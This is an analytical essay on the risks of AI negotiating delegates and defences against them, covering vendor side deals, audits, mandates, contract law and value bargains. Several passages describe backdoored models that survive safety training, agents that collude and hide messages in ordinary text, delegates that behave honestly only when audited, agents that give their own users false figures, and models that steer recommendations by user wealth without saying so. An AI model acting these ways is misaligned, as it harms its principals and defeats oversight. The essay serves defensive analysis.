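To corrupt 10,000 human negotiators, a seller would have to approach them one at a time, and any of them might report the offer, whereas a single arrangement with a vendor could change the delegates of 10,000 clients overnight. At 18 per deal, that arrangement would be worth 180,000, and only a few people would need to know about it. But an auditor can rerun a software delegate many times under controlled conditions, which is impossible with a person.

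Long relationships make secret favours easier, because each side can trust the other to return them. Tirole therefore expects a supervisor to side with whichever party it deals with for longer, and he sees this as one reason organisations move managers between posts and hire outside consultants. An AI vendor might meet a large seller in thousands of negotiations a month but work for a particular buyer only twice a year. The seller could reward the vendor with discounted computing, useful data or a partnership, all of which have innocent explanations.

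A seller might also pay the vendor to limit the delegate's search. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases where the worker pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring. The vendor could do this by not connecting its delegate to a cheaper rival's catalogue. The delegate would then truthfully tell its principal that it had found nothing better.

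### Paid placement

Search engines and online shops already sell prominent positions, usually labeled as ads. A delegate's vendor could secretly sell similar advantages, such as having the delegate prefer certain sellers or haggle less with them. The vendor might not need to change the model. If a delegate tends to accept the first proposal it receives, as agents did in Microsoft's simulated market, the vendor could help a paying seller by delivering that seller's proposals first.

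In *Agentic AI and consumers*, published on March 9, 2026, the CMA warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant", particularly if the business behind it optimises it for sales or other commercial goals. Agents could steer people towards more profitable products that suit them less, and detailed personalisation could make the steering harder to notice. The CMA says such steering is probably unlawful if it harms consumers' economic interests, whether a person or an AI system does it.

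The analysis includes an invented case of an agent that negotiates offers, switches providers and makes purchases for a consumer. The CMA lists hidden incentives and incomplete searches among the risks. Its suggested safeguards include telling the user about affiliations, confirming high-risk actions, keeping audit logs and making clear who is liable if the agent exceeds its instructions. The CMA gives no example of a seller that had paid to have an agent favor it, and it notes that most deployments were still limited and cautious. On October 30, 2026, the CMA and three other regulators published a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents.

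Conflicts of interest are easier to find than side deals. Meta, for instance, sells advertising to many of the businesses that its Muse agent might deal with, and Shopify is a partner. Neither fact shows that Muse favours anyone, but a principal could reasonably ask Meta how it keeps its advertising business separate from the agent.

### One vendor on both sides

A vendor that represents both buyer and seller may know both reservation values. If the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer's value is 80, the vendor could sell either figure to the other side or steer the price itself. It has a reason to favour the client who brings it more business, which will often be a large seller rather than someone buying one item.

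In the Project Deal experiment, Anthropic's models bargained for everyone in the market. Nobody involved had a commercial reason to favour one side, and Anthropic didn't test for favouritism. The claim that a vendor would abuse such a position rests on reasoning about incentives.

The vendor can keep each client's instructions in a separate account and forbid staff to see both, but clients can't easily check this. Clients could threaten to switch vendors, but the CMA warns that consumers may be unable to take their preferences or their agent's "memory" to another company, which would weaken that threat.

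### Loyalties hidden in training

A vendor, a dishonest employee or someone who tampers with the training data could teach a model to concede more to a particular seller. Reading the delegate's instructions wouldn't reveal this, because the bias would be in the model itself.

Training can give a model hidden conditional behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study led by Anthropic, researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment was about code and doesn't show that anyone has trained a commercial delegate to favour a seller.

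Random sampling can easily miss a delegate's bias towards a few sellers. If the delegate favours one seller in 1,000, an audit of 100 randomly chosen sellers will miss that seller about 90 percent of the time. The auditor should therefore start with sellers that have business ties to the delegate's maker.

### Agents that collude with each other

A buyer with a loyal delegate can still lose money if the sellers' agents keep prices high together. Suppose the seller's cost is 40 and the buyer could get the item elsewhere for 65. Splitting the gains equally gives a price of 52.50. If the rival sellers' agents all hold out for 75 instead, the equal-split price rises to 57.50.

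Simulations have produced behaviour like this. Some pairs of agents in Lee and Park's pricing experiments kept profits well above the competitive level when nobody interfered. The CMA points out that pricing algorithms can coordinate without explicitly communicating, especially when a few companies dominate a market and their systems learn from each other.

*The Future of Agentic AI* (March 31, 2026), from the DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators, covers more direct forms of collusion. According to Lewis Silkin's summary, *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), agents in simulations fixed prices, colluded and hid messages in ordinary text. If a buyer's delegate and a seller's agent could hide messages this way, a person reading their transcript might see only polite haggling. Passing on only the formal terms would block most hidden messages, although an odd price such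 as 61.37 could still carry one.

### Steering that nobody paid for

An agent can also work against its principal when nobody has bribed it. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, a study from Carnegie Mellon University and Cisco, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) ran 325,000 trials in which 13 models recommended flights, health insurance plans and computer science doctoral programmes to invented users. Each catalogue had 200 options at fixed prices.

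The researchers created 32 users, all called Alex, who differed in wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. In the basic version, each Alex made the same kind of neutral request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago." The agent could look up the user's profile in some trials and read emails in others. It then recommended five options, and the researchers compared the average price of the options recommended to wealthy and poor users.

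Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every category with reliable results. Nobody had told them to consider wealth. These are the average differences for four models with full access to the profile:

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 |

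Giving the agent a user's profile and emails raised the average flight price by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor ones, compared with an agent that knew nothing about the user. This may sometimes be good service, because a wealthy traveller might well prefer a direct flight or a better seat.

Recommending more expensive flights to wealthy users is harder to defend when they have asked for the cheapest one. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were only $21 and $20. Priyanshu and colleagues conclude that agents override users' preferences in most cases, but these figures support only the narrower claim that Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly did so, while Opus 4.8 largely stopped steering once the user had stated a goal. The models rarely mentioned that they had weighed cost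 against anything else.

Hiding the user's financial details reduced the gap in flight prices to about $20 or less. Hiding other details sometimes widened the gap. When GPT-5.5 couldn't see the user's employment, its gap for insurance rose from $122 to $171 a month. Agents that could read only emails still inferred wealth from them. The flight gap for Opus 4.8 was $248 after it read two emails, but fell to $59 when it could read the whole inbox. A numerical price limit worked better than withholding information and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, but not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

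The study used invented users and single requests, with no haggling over price. A negotiating delegate might behave differently, although larger budgets also led to worse deals in the haggling experiments by Zhu and colleagues. A principal should therefore give a delegate a spending limit and only the personal information it needs for the deal.

These results also make bribery harder to prove. If a delegate keeps choosing expensive options, the vendor can plausibly blame the model's training. An auditor has to check whether the delegate favours expensive options in general or only those from sellers with ties to the vendor.

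### Fee rules and disclosure

The principal's contract can forbid the vendor from accepting anything from counterparties. The ban should cover discounts, data, investments and payments to related companies as well as cash, since a seller will look for whatever the contract leaves out. Even a complete ban depends on the principal's ability to discover breaches.

The vendor's normal fee also affects its incentives. A commission on every completed deal rewards the vendor for closing even bad deals, and a percentage of the price rewards it for paying more. A flat fee avoids both problems but gives the vendor no financial reason to resist a bribe. A vendor that guarantees the buyer's total cost does have such a reason, provided that the contract also fixes the quality, delivery and warranty, and covers what happens if no deal is possible.

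Disclosure lets a principal avoid a vendor with obvious conflicts or watch it more closely. The vendor should provide a signed list of its business ties with likely counterparties and update it when those ties change. Asking the delegate isn't enough, because it can report its vendor's contracts only if they appear in its training data or instructions. A dishonest vendor may leave out the tie that matters, and even an honest list doesn't show how much a conflict has harmed the principal. If every vendor has similar ties, the principal may have no better alternative.

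### Audits

An auditor can send the delegate to two simulated sellers with the same item, asking prices and messages but different names. The first has the name of a company that pays the vendor, and the second has a name with no ties to the vendor. If the delegate repeatedly pays 78 to the first and 60 to the second, a general tendency to choose expensive options can't explain the difference. A famous name might affect the model even without a side deal, so the auditor should also include well-known companies with no ties to the vendor.

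A vendor that recognises an audit could give the auditor's account an honest version of the delegate, or suspend the side deal until the auditor has gone. The tests should run unannounced through ordinary customer accounts, and the auditor should compare the results with real deals. Logs help with that comparison, but a vendor that writes its own logs can leave things out, so the principal should keep its own copy of every offer and message.

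Auditors can be bribed too. Tirole's examples of collusion include auditors who side with the firms they examine, and he notes that a special police force to check the police doesn't solve everything. Rotating auditors regularly gives them less time to build a relationship with the vendor, but a new auditor knows less about the system.

### Independent second delegates

A principal can have another vendor's agent check the first delegate's work or negotiate separately for the same item. If each check has an independent 10 percent chance of exposing a side deal, two checks expose it 19 percent of the time, and the penalty needed in the earlier example falls from 180 to about 95. If both agents miss the same cases, the required penalty stays at 180.

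Models from different companies make similar choices. In the study by Priyanshu and colleagues, the prices that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended to wealthy users had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which tested 17 models in more than 80,000 shopping trials, found that agents from several companies treated customer ratings as nearly decisive, although ratings are often a poor guide to quality. A second delegate that is not corrupt might therefore still approve a poor purchase because it shares the first one's preferences.

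The seller can also target the checker. Mao and colleagues discuss payment systems in which an evaluator agent decides whether goods meet the agreed terms before the money moves. Whoever compromises the evaluator can release payment for bad goods. The principal could offer the second vendor a reward for proof of a side deal, so that the seller would have to offer the vendor more than the reward. A large reward might tempt the vendor to make false accusations, so the principal should pay only for evidence that somebody else can verify.

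A second delegate protects best against side deals when it comes from a different vendor, runs on a different model and has its own sources of market prices. Delegates from different vendors are less independent than they appear if they run on the same model. If the second delegate sees only the first one's summary, it can't find an offer that the first one left out.

### Models the principal controls

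A principal can also run the delegate on its own computers, using a model whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are public. The developer then can't see the negotiations, change the instructions or replace the model. This removes most of the developer's opportunities to sell favourable treatment to the other side after delivering the model.

Self-hosting a model doesn't remove a loyalty already in its weights. The principal can retrain the model, but *Sleeper Agents* suggests that ordinary safety training may leave a hidden behaviour in place. A model the principal can run may also be a weaker negotiator than the best commercial one. If using it loses the principal an average of 4 per deal but avoids a 10 percent risk of losing 18, the principal pays 4 to prevent an expected loss of 1.80. That could still make sense for one very large contract, where a seller has more reason to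 arrange a side deal.

An employee of the principal who can edit the delegate's prompt or raise its price cap can also sell that power to a supplier, much as a purchasing manager could before. The principal can require a second person to approve each change, and can log the changes in a record that neither person can alter. However, two people who have worked together for years may cover for each other.

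## Setting the mandate, human approval and ways to undo a deal

The other side gains less from a bribe, a lie or a planted command if the delegate has little authority to misuse. A principal can limit that authority with a mandate, which sets out what the delegate may agree to without asking. The principal can also require its own approval before a deal becomes binding, and it may have a legal way to cancel a bad deal afterwards. Approval and cancellation help only if somebody notices that the deal is bad.

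### What the principal can keep back

A cap on the price of each deal doesn't stop a delegate from making many bad deals. A counterparty that gets a delegate to pay a $3 fee once can send the same message a thousand times. With a total limit of $20 a day, the delegate has to stop after six payments. But a delegate that has used up its limit also has to pass up good deals until the next day.

The principal can also forbid the delegate to trade away certain things, such as customer data or the right to buy from other suppliers. This stops a seller from accepting a low price and recovering the money through a clause that the delegate undervalues. It also stops the delegate from making some useful trades on its own. Suppose a promise to buy only from one seller would cost the buyer 5 and be worth 12 to the seller. Trading it for a price cut of 8 would leave the buyer 3 better off and the seller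 4 better off, but the delegate would have to refer the proposal to its principal.

Requiring approval before a commitment lets someone who wasn't part of the conversation catch a mistake, but the seller may find another buyer while waiting. A seller who expects the principal to ask for more may also hold back a concession from the agent. For small deals, approval can cost more than it saves. Suppose 5 percent of deals are bad, each bad one loses 15, and the principal catches 60 percent of them. Approval then saves an average of 0.45 per deal, which is less than the cost of a review that takes time worth 2. If the deals and losses are a hundred times larger, approval saves 45 for the same review time.

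A waiting period gives the principal time to check a claimed rival offer or get a quote from a second delegate, and makes false deadlines less effective. The principal can require its own delegate to wait before accepting. A right to cancel after acceptance has to come from the contract or the law, and a seller may charge for it. If the seller expects a 10 percent chance of a cancellation that would cost it 10, it needs to add 1 to the price. If both sides can cancel, the seller can also use the delay to look for a better buyer.

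### How a narrow mandate can strengthen a delegate

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in a 1956 essay on bargaining that a negotiator can gain from having less authority. In one of his examples, a law fixes a government's position and the legislature can't change the law in time, so the other side can see that demanding more would be pointless.

A firm price cap can help a buyer's delegate in the same way. If the delegate is allowed to pay at most 55, and a seller with a cost of 40 knows that nobody can raise this limit before the deadline, the seller has to choose between a gain of 15 and nothing.

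The seller has no reason to believe the delegate when it says it can't go above 55, so the limit needs outside evidence. American Banker's *Payment fraud continues to vex consumers and banks* describes a feature Mastercard is developing, called "verifiable intent", that would confirm who authorised an agent and record that person's instructions. Such a record could make the limit believable if sellers could see it, but it should show them only the limit, because the full instructions might reveal that the item is worth 80 to the buyer.

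A right of approval can weaken this effect, because sellers hold out if they expect an exception. The principal can avoid this by keeping the power to reject a deal but giving up the power to widen the mandate during the talks. A firm limit can still cause deadlock if the seller's agent has one too. If that agent can't go below 65, the two sides will miss a deal that would have created a surplus of 40.

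### Adviser, coach or delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much control people want and what they lose by having it. They had 243 people play the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used, in groups of three. Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. The adviser recommended a move, which the player could change. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could decline the help on any turn.

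| Kind of help | Players who preferred it | Group's gains as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44.0% | 54.3% |
| Coach | 15.2% | 56.3% |
| Delegate | 19.3% | 62.1% |
| None | 21.4% | 53.7% |

Players liked the adviser best, but groups gained most when they had access to the delegate. The evidence for that gain is suggestive at best. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between groups with the delegate and groups without help about 3 percent of the time, or 10 percent after correcting for three comparisons. The figure for groups without help also comes from an earlier study, so the researchers didn't randomly assign people to that condition.

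Using the delegate didn't clearly benefit the person who used it. In the delegate games, players who let it make at least one offer gained 20.1 percent of the group maximum on average, while those who never did gained 21.8 percent. Players in the earlier study gained 17.9 percent. The delegate tended to propose large, uneven trades that were good for the player who received the offer, and its own side gained slightly less per trade. It might not suit a principal who wants a tough negotiator.

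Zhu, Thain and colleagues think the adviser and coach helped less because people filtered out valuable but complicated offers. Players sent the adviser's offer unchanged 70.6 percent of the time, and kept their own offer 69.5 percent of the time after hearing from the coach. The players could exchange only offers and answers, so nobody could lie to an agent or plant a command. The experiment therefore gives some idea of how much people lose by keeping control in an honest market, but it can't show how many attacks human control would stop.

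People seem to especially want to make the final decision themselves. In the delegate games, players used the AI for 48.5 percent of their offers but only 26.4 percent of their decisions to accept or refuse. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) cites a survey with a similar pattern. Half of Americans had bought something with AI's help, but only 24 percent of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay.

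### When approval catches a bad deal

Keeping the final decision helps the principal only if they know something the delegate doesn't, or judge the same information better. If a seller has convinced the delegate that the item cost the seller 70, the delegate will honestly report that 74 is a good price. A delegate that has obeyed a planted command may not mention it. In tests by Pan and colleagues, some agents gave their own users false figures for the other side's offer.

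Approval based on a poor summary can be worse than no approval. Suppose 10 percent of the deals a delegate proposes would each lose the principal 15, and the rest would each gain it 20. If the summaries make both kinds look equally good, and the principal rejects one deal in ten on instinct, approval avoids an average loss of 0.15 per proposed deal but gives up an average gain of 1.80. A better-informed principal might reject 80 percent of the bad deals and 5 percent of the good ones. Approval would then avoid an average loss of 1.20 and give up an average gain of 0.90, a net benefit of only 0.30 per proposed deal before accounting for the time approval takes.

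The approval request should therefore come from a conventional program that copies the terms from the counterparty's formal offer. ConsumerAffairs advises shoppers to check the seller, the exact item, the quantity, the total price and the payment method before authorising an order. Checking these details would reveal a wrong item or a hidden fee, but not a price that is too high. Participants in Project Deal could see what they had paid, but mostly didn't notice what a weaker delegate had cost them. The request should also show the benchmark the principal set before the talks and any rival quotes, because approval mostly adds delay if the principal can't say what the terms are worth.

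### Whose deal it is

When an AI agent accepts bad terms, the law usually treats the deal as its principal's. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the main US state law on electronic contracts. Under Maine's version (Maine Legislature, *Automated transaction*), two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did.

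The Act also gives people a right to cancel some mistakes, but mainly when they deal with somebody else's agent. Someone who mistakenly orders 1,000 parts instead of 100 from a seller's automated system can cancel if the system gave them no chance to correct the error, as long as they report it promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and haven't benefited from them. If a buyer's own delegate makes the same mistake, the buyer generally has to rely on the ordinary law of mistake. A principal whose delegate deals with people should therefore have it ask them to confirm the final terms. Otherwise, those people may be able to cancel.

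UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. The Model Law has force only in countries that enact it. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed on another method. A surprising outcome alone doesn't change this. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) explains that businesses bear the risk of what their systems do. Other laws govern any claim against the company that supplied the system.

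### Cancelling a manipulated deal

An optional article of the Model Law makes an exception when the user could not reasonably have expected an action and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. The other side then can't rely on that action. The exception covers programming errors, outside interference and odd results from a system that works as designed.

A seller who planted a command to accept a price of 200 for an item worth 80 would probably lose the deal under this article. If a stranger had planted the command on a web page and the seller had no reason to suspect it, the sale would stand. The drafters meant the article for outcomes that the principal would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, so paying 74 instead of 60 because of a high opening offer is unlikely to qualify. Approval could weaken the principal's case, since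 a deal they personally approved is hard to call unexpected. The parties can agree to exclude the article, so a principal should check whether the seller's standard terms do so.

Under ordinary contract law in the United States, a party can also sometimes cancel a deal because of a mistake that the other side had reason to know about, unless the party asking to cancel bore the risk of that mistake. A court might decide that a principal who sent an untested agent had taken that risk. A party can usually cancel if a deliberate lie about an important fact led it to agree. A lie about a bike's brakes is a stronger reason to cancel than a bluff about the seller's lowest price.

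A deliberate lie is harder to prove if the seller's agent made it up, as the attacker optimised by Wang, Politi and colleagues did with its fake official notices. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to determine what a party knew or intended when software acted for it, but left this to judges. One suggestion was to look at how the party had programmed the system and the circumstances in which the party used it.

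### Compensation for a false statement

A misled party may be able to get money back without proving that anyone meant to deceive it, as in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt booked flights after a grandmother's death. Air Canada's chatbot had suggested that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the ticket was issued, but the airline didn't allow claims after travel.

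Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada had been careless, and that Moffatt had no reason to check the chatbot's answer against another page. It awarded C$650.88 for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees. (The decision contains two addition errors, and its itemised prices give a difference of C$670.88.) Moffatt had already taken the flights, so the tribunal could only award compensation.

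A buyer could make a similar claim if a seller's agent carelessly gave the buyer's delegate false information about a product, and a principal could face such a claim over its own delegate's statements. But Moffatt was a customer asking a company about its own policy, and a court might expect more checking from a business that uses an agent to negotiate. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which is another reason for a principal to keep its own copy of every message.

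A consumer may get a faster result from a bank. Mondaq's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that US law typically limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised payments to $50 on a credit card and up to $500 on a debit card, if the consumer gives proper notice. But a principal who told a delegate to spend up to 80 will struggle to argue that a payment of 79 was unauthorised, whatever the seller did to get it.

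### The banks' proposals

Six banks addressed some of these problems in *Building Trust in Agentic Commerce*, published on September 22, 2026. They are ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest. According to PYMNTS, the banks think that it's unclear who is liable when an agent's purchase goes wrong, and that disputes don't involve everyone responsible.

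According to InfoCom's *Έξι τράπεζες προτείνουν πέντε αρχές για ασφαλείς αγορές μέσω agentic AI* (2026), six banks want customers to control what an agent may do, and want auditable records of the customer's instructions and intentions. They also propose that liability reflect where a risk or error entered the transaction. The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn* adds that the banks plan to discuss proposals with policymakers, including a requirement to disclose when an AI agent takes part.

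These principles are voluntary and have no timetable. The liability rule would also be hard to apply to a manipulated deal, where the seller may have written a misleading message, the vendor supplied a model that acted on it, and the principal set a loose limit. The banks have an interest in who is held liable, because card issuers generally have to reimburse the customer first and then try to recover the money from others.

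### What these remedies depend on

Cancellation and compensation both require a court, or a body such as a tribunal or payment network, with power over the counterparty, and a loss that the principal can recognise and prove. A buyer who pays $74 instead of $60 may never find out, and suing over $14 makes little sense when Moffatt had to pay C$125 in fees to bring a claim. Across 1,000 such deals the loss comes to $14,000, but the buyer would need good records to show that the same tactic caused it each time.

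Cancelling a deal also requires that the parties can give back what they received. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a person who has already benefited from a mistaken order can't cancel it. This may rule out cancelling a purchase of information, since returning a document doesn't erase what the buyer learned from it. A court also can't make a seller forget a reservation value that a delegate has revealed. Money can make up for some of these losses, but not for the loss of a forest that a principal valued on moral grounds, if a delegate wrongly signed it away and the new owner cut it down.

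## Deciding whether to delegate an irreversible bargain over values

When groups bargain over land, wildlife or rules that will last for generations, a bad deal may be permanent. One argument holds that nobody should leave such a bargain to an AI delegate:

1. AI delegates have flaws that a counterparty can exploit.
2. High stakes give the counterparty a strong reason to search for those flaws.
3. Nobody can undo the deal afterwards.
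4. No court or other outside body will correct it.
5. So nobody should delegate such a bargain to an AI system.

The case against using an AI delegate also depends on the alternatives being safer. The group could send people instead or not bargain at all. But a counterparty can manipulate people too, and a group that refuses to bargain gives up whatever a good deal would have brought it.

### How well the premises hold

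There is good evidence that current AI delegates can be exploited. Wang, Politi and colleagues tested six models, and an optimised attacker made each of them lose money on average. A limit written in code can prevent such losses if a program can calculate what a deal is worth, but in a bargain over values that calculation depends on the principal's moral views, which may be vague or incomplete.

Better models may help negotiators resist manipulation as well as carry it out. Some models already resist planted commands much better than others, and a strong model might find a trap that a human lawyer would miss in a long contract. But the counterparty can use better models too, and even superhuman Go programs had weaknesses that much weaker players could exploit. The available tests don't show which side gains more as models improve.

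A counterparty is more likely to search hard for flaws in a delegate when the stakes are high. If it stands to gain $1 billion, spending $10 million on rehearsal is profitable if that raises its chance of success by more than 1 percentage point. Groups motivated by moral concerns may also cheat if they think their cause justifies it. Ord notes that under most forms of consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, people should break their side of a moral trade if there is no enforcement and doing so wouldn't harm their reputation. A counterparty has fewer chances to find flaws if it meets the delegate only once and can't rent a copy.

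Whether a deal is irreversible depends partly on its terms. In Ord's example of the vegetarian and the donor, either can end the arrangement at any time. A community could lease out its land for five years instead of selling it, and forbid the tenant to cut down trees. However, *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could make iron-clad contracts possible. Such contracts would let groups trade without trusting each other, but they would also make a deal reached through manipulation permanent.

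If two communities are under the same courts, a court can correct their deal, although it can't restore a felled forest. Deals between states, or over resources that no legal system governs, are less likely to be corrected by an outside body. Forethought also doubts that groups with very different values would all accept a stable legal system that reliably prevented threats. Before deciding who should bargain, a group should therefore check whether it can limit how long the deal lasts or place it under a court that both sides accept.

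### Why it is hard to tell whether a value bargain went badly

Moral concessions have no market price, so nobody can check one against rival quotes as a buyer would. Ord points out that there may be no sensible way to add up or average the gains from a moral trade across different moral views. The Nash bargaining solution partly avoids this problem because it doesn't need a common unit. If one side multiplied all its points by ten, the same deal would still give the largest product of gains. But the solution requires honest figures from both sides. If community B in the earlier land trade pretended to value forest and farmland equally, the Nash solution would cut A's gain from 50 to 25.

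There are also some things that people won't trade for anything. Suppose a community will never give up its burial ground. If its delegate assigns the burial ground a value of 1,000, the other side can offer land that the delegate values at 1,001, and the delegate will accept. A ban on trading the burial ground represents the community's view better than a large number. However, the other side can't easily check whether such a ban reflects what a group really values, so a dishonest group could declare an ordinary field sacred to get more in return for everything else.

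Chen's MIT thesis, *Preserving Human Autonomy in AI-Mediated Negotiations* (2025), studied AI agents in simulated negotiations. The agents did well when trading ordinary interests, but when beliefs and values were involved, they tended to oversimplify the moral reasoning or obscure cultural considerations. Chen recommends that a human check the results. That would help if the agent has misunderstood the group's values, but not if the other side has changed those values.

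Suppose B's agent persuades A that a unit of forest is worth six times as much as a unit of farmland, instead of three. The bad land deal, which lost A 10 points by its original values, now looks like a gain of 5. A's delegate may represent A's new values perfectly, and A may be pleased with the result. An auditor who judges the deal by A's current values will find no loss, but using the old values assumes that A had no good reason to change its mind.

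A might have had a good reason, for example if it had learned that the forest protected its water supply. To tell learning from manipulation, the group can write down its values and the reasons for them before talks begin. It can also keep some members away from the counterparty and give them the same evidence in a neutral written form. If only the members who talked to the counterparty change their minds, something other than the evidence may have moved them. This doesn't prove manipulation, because people can also understand evidence better from a conversation than from a document.

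### People are open to persuasion too

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied how well AI persuades people, using almost 19,000 text conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had chatted about a neutral topic.

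The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points, and AI raised it by a further 4.6. Coaching that let the debaters practise against the AI did not significantly improve their results. In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased donations by about 7 pence on average and AI by about 21 pence.

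These results weaken the assumption that a group is safe if it sends humans to face an AI counterparty. They don't show that people are as easy to exploit as AI delegates, because the study had no AI targets. The participants were strangers to the persuaders, had little to lose by changing their minds, and weren't negotiating for anyone. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators might have been more persuasive than the people they tested, but they didn't examine whether negotiators resist persuasion better.

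These results also show a risk in letting the group vote on a deal. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the type of human persuader. Suppose 60 percent of a community opposes a land deal and an AI persuader talks to all of them. At the rate in the study, support would rise from 40 to about 69 percent. Human persuaders would raise it to between 54 and 60 percent, so they could win the vote too. This example probably overstates the effect, because real voters can refuse to chat and some would change their minds without talking to a persuader.

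The study suggests that a group could slow the counterparty down by limiting how much it may send each day, and could check its claims before members read them. The AI wrote 294 words per reply on average and answered almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Members can't be expected to filter out false claims themselves, because participants' sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate.

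The second defence is to wait before voting. The researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. A vote held several months after contact ends might escape most of the influence of a single conversation. But the study didn't test whether repeated conversations make the effect last, and it measured opinions about policies. Changes in those opinions may fade faster than changes in basic values.

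### What a group loses by refusing to bargain

The gains from a value bargain can be very large when groups care about different things. In one of Forethought's examples, most people want a familiar kind of utopia and a smaller group wants to create as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority gets our galaxy and the minority gets all the other galaxies humanity can reach, each group may get nearly everything it wants. Groups can also share a project, as when people who value bliss and people who value wisdom might create a society whose members have both.

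These gains are speculative, and they shrink when groups compete for the same thing. Two people who care most about worship but believe in different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with someone who cares most about the environment. Gains are also less likely if each group always wants more resources and has its own very specific idea of how best to use them. Such groups lose little by refusing to bargain, so they have less reason to risk a permanent mistake.

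Refusal can also let the other side act first. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) divides a negotiation into two phases. In the first, each AI agent can make binding commitments about how it will bargain, look for information about the other's commitments, or prepare further. The second begins when each agent knows the complete bargaining procedure the other has committed to. The agents then divide the resource if their demands are compatible. If they have locked in demands that add up to more than the whole, each carries out its plan for failed talks, which may include fighting.

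For example, suppose two groups are dividing 100 units of land. Each can lock in a demand for 60 or wait. If only one locks in its demand, the other accepts 40, and if both wait, they get 50 each. If both lock in 60 before seeing what the other has done, neither gets anything. When the chance that the other group locks in its demand is *p*, the expected results are

lock in: 60 × (1 − *p*)

wait: 40 × *p* + 50 × (1 − *p*)

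Locking in is better if *p* is below 20 percent. If a clash also led to a conflict in which each side lost 50, locking in would be better only if *p* were below 10 percent. Two groups that each think the other is unlikely to commit could therefore both lock in their demands and end up with the worst result.

Waiting is also dangerous for a group that will accept anything. In an example from DiGiovanni, an agent demands 100 percent if it can prove that the other agent would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. Against such a counterparty, the group that waits could end up with almost nothing instead of 40. The model allows partial commitments, so the group can publicly commit to a minimum to protect itself and leave the other terms open rather than rush into a complete deal.

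The model is a reason to take early commitments seriously, but it doesn't estimate how often they will occur. It also assumes that all commitments are credible and that neither side has private information, so it can't show how much a false claim or planted command would change the outcome.

### Threats against what the group cares about

The information that makes a moral trade possible also makes threats possible. To trade with a group that cares about animals, the other side has to know that the group cares. The other side can then threaten to mistreat animals unless the group hands over resources. Forethought argues that the group may be worse off than if the threatener didn't exist, whether or not it gives in.

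Carrying out threats could destroy a lot of value even if it used few resources. If 5 percent of all resources were used this way, and each unit did 19 times as much harm as an ordinary unit did good, the harm would cancel out all the good done by the other 95 percent. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that unprevented threats could leave the future worse than nothing. This depends on how heavily a moral view weighs bad outcomes, and there is no estimate of how likely such threats are.

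A threat can be hard to distinguish from an ordinary offer. Ord gives the example of someone who doesn't care about animals but starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Ord expects people to stop making such offers in any area where they clearly do more harm than good. That correction works for small, repeated trades, but it comes too late for a group that has already given up its land in a permanent deal.

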